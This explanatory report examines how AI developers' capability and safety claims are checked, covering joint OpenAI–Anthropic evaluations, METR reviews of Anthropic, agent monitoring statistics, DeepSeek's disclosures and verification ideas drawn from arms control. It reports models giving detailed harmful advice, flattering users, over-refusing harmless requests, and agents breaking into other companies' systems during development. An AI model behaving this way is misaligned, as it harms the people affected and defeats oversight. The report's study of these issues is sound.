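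The incident rules also have gaps. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it might not count a case where a model broke into another company's systems but nobody got hurt.

### When two companies tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. They published the results together on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) called the joint evaluation the first of its kind. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the other could finish its tests.

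*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude played users and other characters in thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's own. Claude Opus 4 then scored each conversation, usually with no indication of which model had taken part.

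GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests than Anthropic's researchers had expected. The two models gave detailed advice on attacking sporting events and making drugs, often after a single direct request. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, though it refused harmless requests more often. Every model except o3 flattered its users to some degree.

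Anthropic's results are fairly believable because they favoured o3, a competitor's model. But most of the tests measured how the models tended to behave, so they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI had described its models' capabilities accurately. Anthropic's testers couldn't see the models' private reasoning or test o3-pro, the most advanced reasoning model OpenAI then offered. All the models tested were already public, so neither company learned what the other had not released.

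### Two checks on Anthropic in 2026

In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model couldn't easily replace even entry-level researchers, so the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

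The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modestly better tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who put it at 1%.

Five of the 16 participants first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, then wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. But one of them had never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

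METR relied largely on evidence from outside the report when it accepted that the risk was low. By then the public had used Opus 4.6 for months, and no one had credibly reported that it had automated a field of research. An official who accepted the report's conclusion in February would have been right, but would not have had enough reason to believe it. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review, though it let METR publish without redactions.

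The second check covered the speed of Anthropic's progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic's figure lies well inside METR's range of uncertainty, but both figures depend on Anthropic's internal index of benchmarks, so a fault in the index could have affected both.

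The system card was roughly right, but METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. DeepSeek overstated its model's standing, since its own figures for V4 Pro implied a much smaller lag than CAISI measured. Companies benefit from making a model look capable when they are selling it and limited when they are arguing that it is safe. Two cases can't prove that companies misstate capabilities deliberately, but readers have reason to consider the purpose of each document.

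### Numbers that only the company can check

In September 2026 Anthropic released an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its work at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February.

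Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Outsiders can't read those records, so they can't check how the company divided the work into tasks. Suppose AI led ten of a company's 100 tasks. If staff began recording each of those ten as three smaller tasks, AI's share in a simple count would rise from 10% to 25% (30 of 120), even though the work hadn't changed.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that companies may use AI to judge work that AI produced. An AI judge that overrates AI's work could inflate the result. For example, if the true share in August had been 18%, and the judge had wrongly counted a tenth of the other tasks as led by Claude, the published figure would have been 26%.

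A constant error of this size can't explain the rise, though, because it would have produced a share of at least 10% in February, when Anthropic reported under 1%. A change in the judge or the records between the two dates could explain some of it, and an outsider can't rule that out.

Anthropic's monitoring figures are also hard to interpret. Its monitor analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. This low rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most of their misbehaviour. To tell which, someone would have to plant known violations and count how many the monitor caught. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, but people look at only about 50 of them.

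Some self-reported figures are easier to check than others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, accounts for 4.5% of public contributions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone can count the public contributions that carry Claude Code's label, but outsiders can't count the code in Anthropic's private systems. Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it doesn't show how much of the company's research depended on that code.

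Raj says in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to keep publishing these measurements and to have outside evaluators monitor the main ones. An evaluator with access to the records could settle most of these doubts, at least for readers who trust the evaluator.

### What DeepSeek's openness taught others

DeepSeek revealed a lot to its competitors in December 2024, when it published a technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. The report gave V3's size, its design and the amount of its training data in tokens (fragments of words). It also gave the cost of the final training run as about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour. DeepSeek also stated that this figure left out earlier research, so investors who treated it as the whole cost were reading carelessly, and further disclosure might not have helped them.

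DeepSeek's paper on R1 described how the company had trained the model by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program could check. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Hugging Face started a public attempt to reproduce R1 within about a week. The paper thus showed competitors how much DeepSeek understood and gave developers who lacked the method something to copy.

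Sam Altman wrote in an online discussion on 31 January 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. OpenAI released two open-weight models that August. Altman's comment is good evidence that DeepSeek's release affected what OpenAI said, but weaker evidence that it led OpenAI to release the two models, since OpenAI had other commercial reasons to do so.

DeepSeek's open weights let governments test its models themselves, as CAISI later did. But the weights don't reveal which chips DeepSeek used, so American officials who wanted to know whether export controls were working still had to rely on the company's word or their own intelligence gathering. DeepSeek scored only 32 on the 2025 transparency index.

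### Did the reports of 2026 change anyone's mind?

The incident reports of summer 2026 corrected some developers' beliefs about their own systems. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI recognise what its agents had done, and OpenAI's announcement prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own break-ins. The sequence of events is well documented in both cases, and Anthropic's search that week has no other obvious cause.

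The political effects are much less clear. By mid-September Amodei and Altman were both urging a slower pace. But Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that anxiety had also risen after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The incidents probably contributed to the calls for restraint, but nobody can separate their effect from the effects of Coxon's resignation and the companies' own research. The news did not change President Trump's public position. He called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

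Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's November report on Anthropic persuaded many people to expect rapid self-improvement sooner. He changed his own view only slightly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying much the same thing, and he wondered why others hadn't believed them.

Fearon's argument suggests that a statement from METR could be more persuasive than an identical one from Anthropic. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors and rivals had reason to discount its claims of fast progress. METR had less to gain. According to ETV Bharat, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models.

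Even here the evidence is thin, because Mowshowitz is describing the people he reads, and nobody surveyed their beliefs before and after. OpenAI or Google could plausibly have revised its estimate of Anthropic, but companies don't usually publish such estimates, and they may already have known what was disclosed from former employees or shared contacts. Disclosure has corrected some developers' errors about their own models, but the idea that it has helped competitors or governments judge one another more accurately is still mostly a reasonable guess.

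### What silence gives away

Keeping quiet can also inform a rival. Physicists published openly on nuclear fission after it was discovered in late 1938, but by the middle of 1940 American scientists had agreed to hold back their papers. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals in a university library for responses to his own work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped writing about the subject.

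Flyorov concluded that the research had become secret because the Americans were working on a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He was right about the Americans, but the effect of his letter is hard to judge because Soviet spies had already reported on British atomic research in 1941. Stalin's government ordered work on fission to resume in September 1942.

Flyorov inferred from the silence that a programme probably existed, but he could not tell how far it had got. The first American reactor was still eight months away when he wrote. He could infer this much only because the silence was new. When a frontier developer refuses to reveal a model's size today, competitors learn very little, because most frontier developers refuse too. They might learn more if a company that had published regularly on one method suddenly stopped.

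Secrecy can therefore leave a rival with good reason to think that a programme exists but no idea how far it has progressed, which is when calm judgement is hardest. Compton was in this position when he warned about the German bomb in 1942.

### The price of openness

The most obvious drawback of disclosure is copying, which Anthropic cited when it redacted METR's report. Sam McCandlish added that helping others go faster would increase the risks METR was worried about. DeepSeek's papers show that competitors pick up methods a company publishes.

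A company can reduce this drawback by publishing its speed without explaining it. METR's public report did this for Anthropic. Readers learned how much the company had sped up, but the redactions mean they have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. The companies that disclose most may have less to lose by it. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs lead the transparency index. All three sell mainly to businesses, and none is at the frontier.

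Disclosure can also weaken security, because a detailed account of what a company's monitoring misses would help a thief or a disloyal employee. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that companies send indicators of insider threats to regulators confidentially, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes limiting some measures of automation to governments or auditors. These restrictions protect the information from most outsiders, but competitors still have to guess at it, and spies can look for it in more places.

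The third objection is that news of a rival's progress encourages a race. In some of the formal models, competitors take fewer precautions once they know they are level, and American officials cited R1 as a reason to move faster. But governments also race on the basis of guesses, as the missile gap and Flyorov's letter show. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies could find it easier to hold back if each could see the others' internal progress.

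It is too early to tell which effect METR's report on Anthropic will have. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, but OpenAI set that target before METR published anything about Anthropic's acceleration.

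## How could estimates be made more accurate?

Readers have to take much of what AI companies disclose on trust. Estimates can improve if someone independent checks claims, or if analysts more carefully use the evidence they already have. The main proposals differ in what they let people see and in who has to agree to them.

| Remedy | What people can see | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, records and staff | The company |
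| Audits under a law | Whatever the law covers | The legislature |
| Satellite images and power records | Buildings, cooling and electricity | Usually nobody |
| Inspections under a treaty | The sites or chips the treaty covers | Both governments |
| Incident channel | What each government chooses to report | Both governments |
| Scoring forecasts, competing teams | Nothing new | The organisation's leaders |

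### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei promised to give outside teams "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. The teams would report incidents and examine both the company's finished models and how it trains them. He called this the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down.

Testers who see only a finished model miss some important information. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally, and that the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. No test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened during development. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument. But OpenAI's own timeline supports the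 argument, because the first signs of trouble were in internal records.

The six METR employees now working inside Anthropic can publish their findings without the company's approval. According to CNA, Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe the kind of information removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. In METR's separate study of Anthropic's research speed, the company could redact anything that wasn't public. It is unclear whether the new terms would have let METR publish the evidence redacted from that study.

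Anthropic's other evaluators have less access or are less independent of the company. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays for evaluations by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it has run a joint business group since December 2025. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties like these.

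OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's. METR's staff may soon be better placed than anyone to judge the gap between the two companies, but they may not publish their view, since METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies in its May report.

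Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too small, had close social ties to AI companies' staff, and could lose its access whenever Anthropic wished. METR had disclosed the social ties itself, and Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced the publication terms. His point about access still holds. Anthropic compares the arrangement with the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't remove those inspectors.

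METR's study of Anthropic's research speed gives some idea of what a small team can do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included around 15 interviews. The estimate was imprecise, varying from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analysed the data. It was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

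### Who chooses the auditor?

A law can prevent a company from refusing an audit. Illinois has a law on independent audits of frontier developers, but their value will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework can confirm that it ran the tests it promised, but not that the tests were good.

Who hires the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.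 These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so assigning them at random would be difficult. A central fund would be easier to arrange. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, because two honest teams can get different scores from the same model.

### Counting chips and power

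Analysts can photograph a company's data centre from orbit without its permission. If a site can draw 300 megawatts, and each AI chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, the site can run at most 200,000 chips. Counts like this can correct wild claims about a rival's resources, much as photographs from the Corona satellites corrected estimates of how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had.

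Satellite images are much less useful for judging the AI models a rival has built. A company that uses half its chips to train its next model looks the same from above as one that uses a tenth, but has five times as much computing power for training. The type of chip matters too, because an analyst who assumed that a Chinese site used Nvidia's best chips when it used Huawei's would greatly overestimate its computing power.

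Governments could also check where individual chips are. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. The method works only if the manufacturer builds in the feature and the owner keeps the chip connected. It could reveal smuggling, but not who is renting the chips. For example, American officials say Moonshot used banned American chips in Thailand. A location check alone would have shown that the chips were in Thailand, but not who was using them.

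### Why states refuse inspectors

A government generally needs a rival's cooperation to find out how the rival uses its chips. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why states seldom cooperate, even when both sides would save money by arming less. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is keeping its promises, but what they see may also help its enemies defeat it.

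An agreement is possible only if the least monitoring that would satisfy the rival is no more than the most that the inspected state can safely allow. Otherwise, the two states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal and neither intends to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq in the 1990s as one of their cases. Saddam Hussein had destroyed his chemical stockpile, but to prove it he had to open sites belonging to the security services that protected him. American intelligence used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on those services, and American and British forces bombed some of their buildings in December 1998. Outsiders saw his obstruction of the inspections as a sign of hidden weapons, but he may partly have been protecting himself.

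The tradeoff is at least as hard for AI. An inspector who learns how a company trains its models could pass on the method, and one who maps a data centre's defences could help a saboteur. Sam McCandlish's defence of Anthropic's redactions reflects a similar problem between an American company and an American non-profit, and rival governments would trust each other much less than those two do.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

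In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and reported no violations. Their job was to account for the nuclear material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium at undeclared sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors didn't visit. The inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had to accept much more intrusive inspections.

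The inspectors had followed the rules, but governments that took their reports as evidence about the whole country were badly misled. The IAEA's members then tightened the rules with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997. It gives inspectors access to more sites at short notice and lets them take environmental samples, which can contain traces of secret enrichment. The protocol binds only countries that accept it.

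Inspectors with much stronger powers returned to Iraq in late 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He was right, but the invasion began less than two weeks later. Some American officials distrusted the inspectors because inspections had missed so much before 1991.

### What inspectors could count under the INF Treaty

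Inspectors had an easier task under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Finding even one after the deadline for destroying them would have proved a violation. Each side listed its missiles and where it kept them, and the other sent people to count them and watch their destruction. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

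A Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. American inspectors kept watch outside its gates for 13 years and could X-ray part of a missile container as it left. The image distinguished the two types but showed little of the permitted missile's design. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the negotiators had found a level of monitoring between *m* and *n*.

Even these inspections had gaps. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had 24 missiles of a banned type. The Soviet Union had supplied them, but neither side had listed them. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, and Russia denied it, no inspectors were in place to help settle the matter. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

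### Proving a fact without showing the model

Several researchers have proposed something like the Votkinsk X-ray for AI. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are processing, a short code that changes if the weights change. The developer would use its training records to show inspectors which training run produced each fingerprint. Inspectors could then check, without taking the weights away, whether the run broke an agreed limit.

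Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips. If 1% of a country's chips took part in a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But this works only if the inspectors have a complete list of the country's chips. A country with an undeclared data centre could pass every check, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha, so Shavit's scheme also depends on tracking chips from the factory.

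*Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) describes how a developer can use cryptography to prove that a particular model got a particular score on a test without revealing the model's weights. Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the test, which is a serious obstacle for frontier models.

Proof of a model's test score would stop a developer from inventing a high one, but a developer that wanted to look weak could use poor elicitation and then truthfully prove that its model did badly. The proof also wouldn't show whether the developer had a better model elsewhere. Such methods are therefore more promising for checking a limit on training than for measuring a developer's lead.

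### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. They had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

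An incident channel between the US and China could correct the especially dangerous error of mistaking an accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The government responsible could quickly explain what had happened, if it knew. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share.

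The other government would also have to believe the explanation. By Fearon's reasoning, a state that had ordered an attack would call it an accident too. The message would be more convincing if it included technical records that the victim could compare with its own, although these might expose weaknesses in the sender's systems.

When the two governments announced the channel, they gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would count or what information they would share, according to InfoCom. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. No public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by the end of that month, so it is unclear whether it took place.

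Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the week before that date. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. For now, the agreement gives each country almost no new evidence about what the other can do.

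### Putting numbers on beliefs

Developers and governments can make better use of existing evidence without a rival's consent. In 1951 American intelligence agencies warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording. The answer "unlikely" in Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 was similarly vague.

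When people state their estimates as probabilities, the estimates can be scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25. An analyst who makes ten forecasts at 80% averages 0.16 if eight come true. If only five do, the average is 0.34, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

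In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts were very accurate, though the analysts had been slightly too cautious. By contrast, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that national security officials were overconfident. The difference may be because analysts writing formal reports have more time and more review. An organisation needs to score its own forecasts to know which of these faults it has. Training can also help. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved scores in a forecasting tournament by 6% to 11%.

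AI companies could ask staff to predict a model's test results before running the tests, or a competitor's scores before its next release. Governments could forecast the lead over China in the same way, if they first chose a benchmark and a date. These questions are narrower than the ones leaders care about, and nobody can score a forecast about an internal model that its developer never discloses.

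### Team B

An organisation can also ask a second team to challenge its analysts. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders examine the evidence behind the agency's estimates of Soviet forces. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet strategic aims under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. The organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did.

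Team B reasonably complained that the CIA assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But Team B made some large errors too. It forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was about 235. It also looked for evidence of a Soviet system that could detect submarines without using sound. Finding none, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one unnoticed.

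An internal review in 1989 found that the CIA's estimates since the mid-1970s had also repeatedly exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. A team of sceptics might have caught that error, but Team B pushed for even higher estimates.

A director who doesn't know which way the analysts err should recruit some challengers who think the estimate is too high and others who think it is too low. It also helps to make each team state in advance what evidence would change its mind. Team B's bomber forecast was specific enough to be proved wrong, but its members could have treated whatever a search for the submarine detector found as support for their view.
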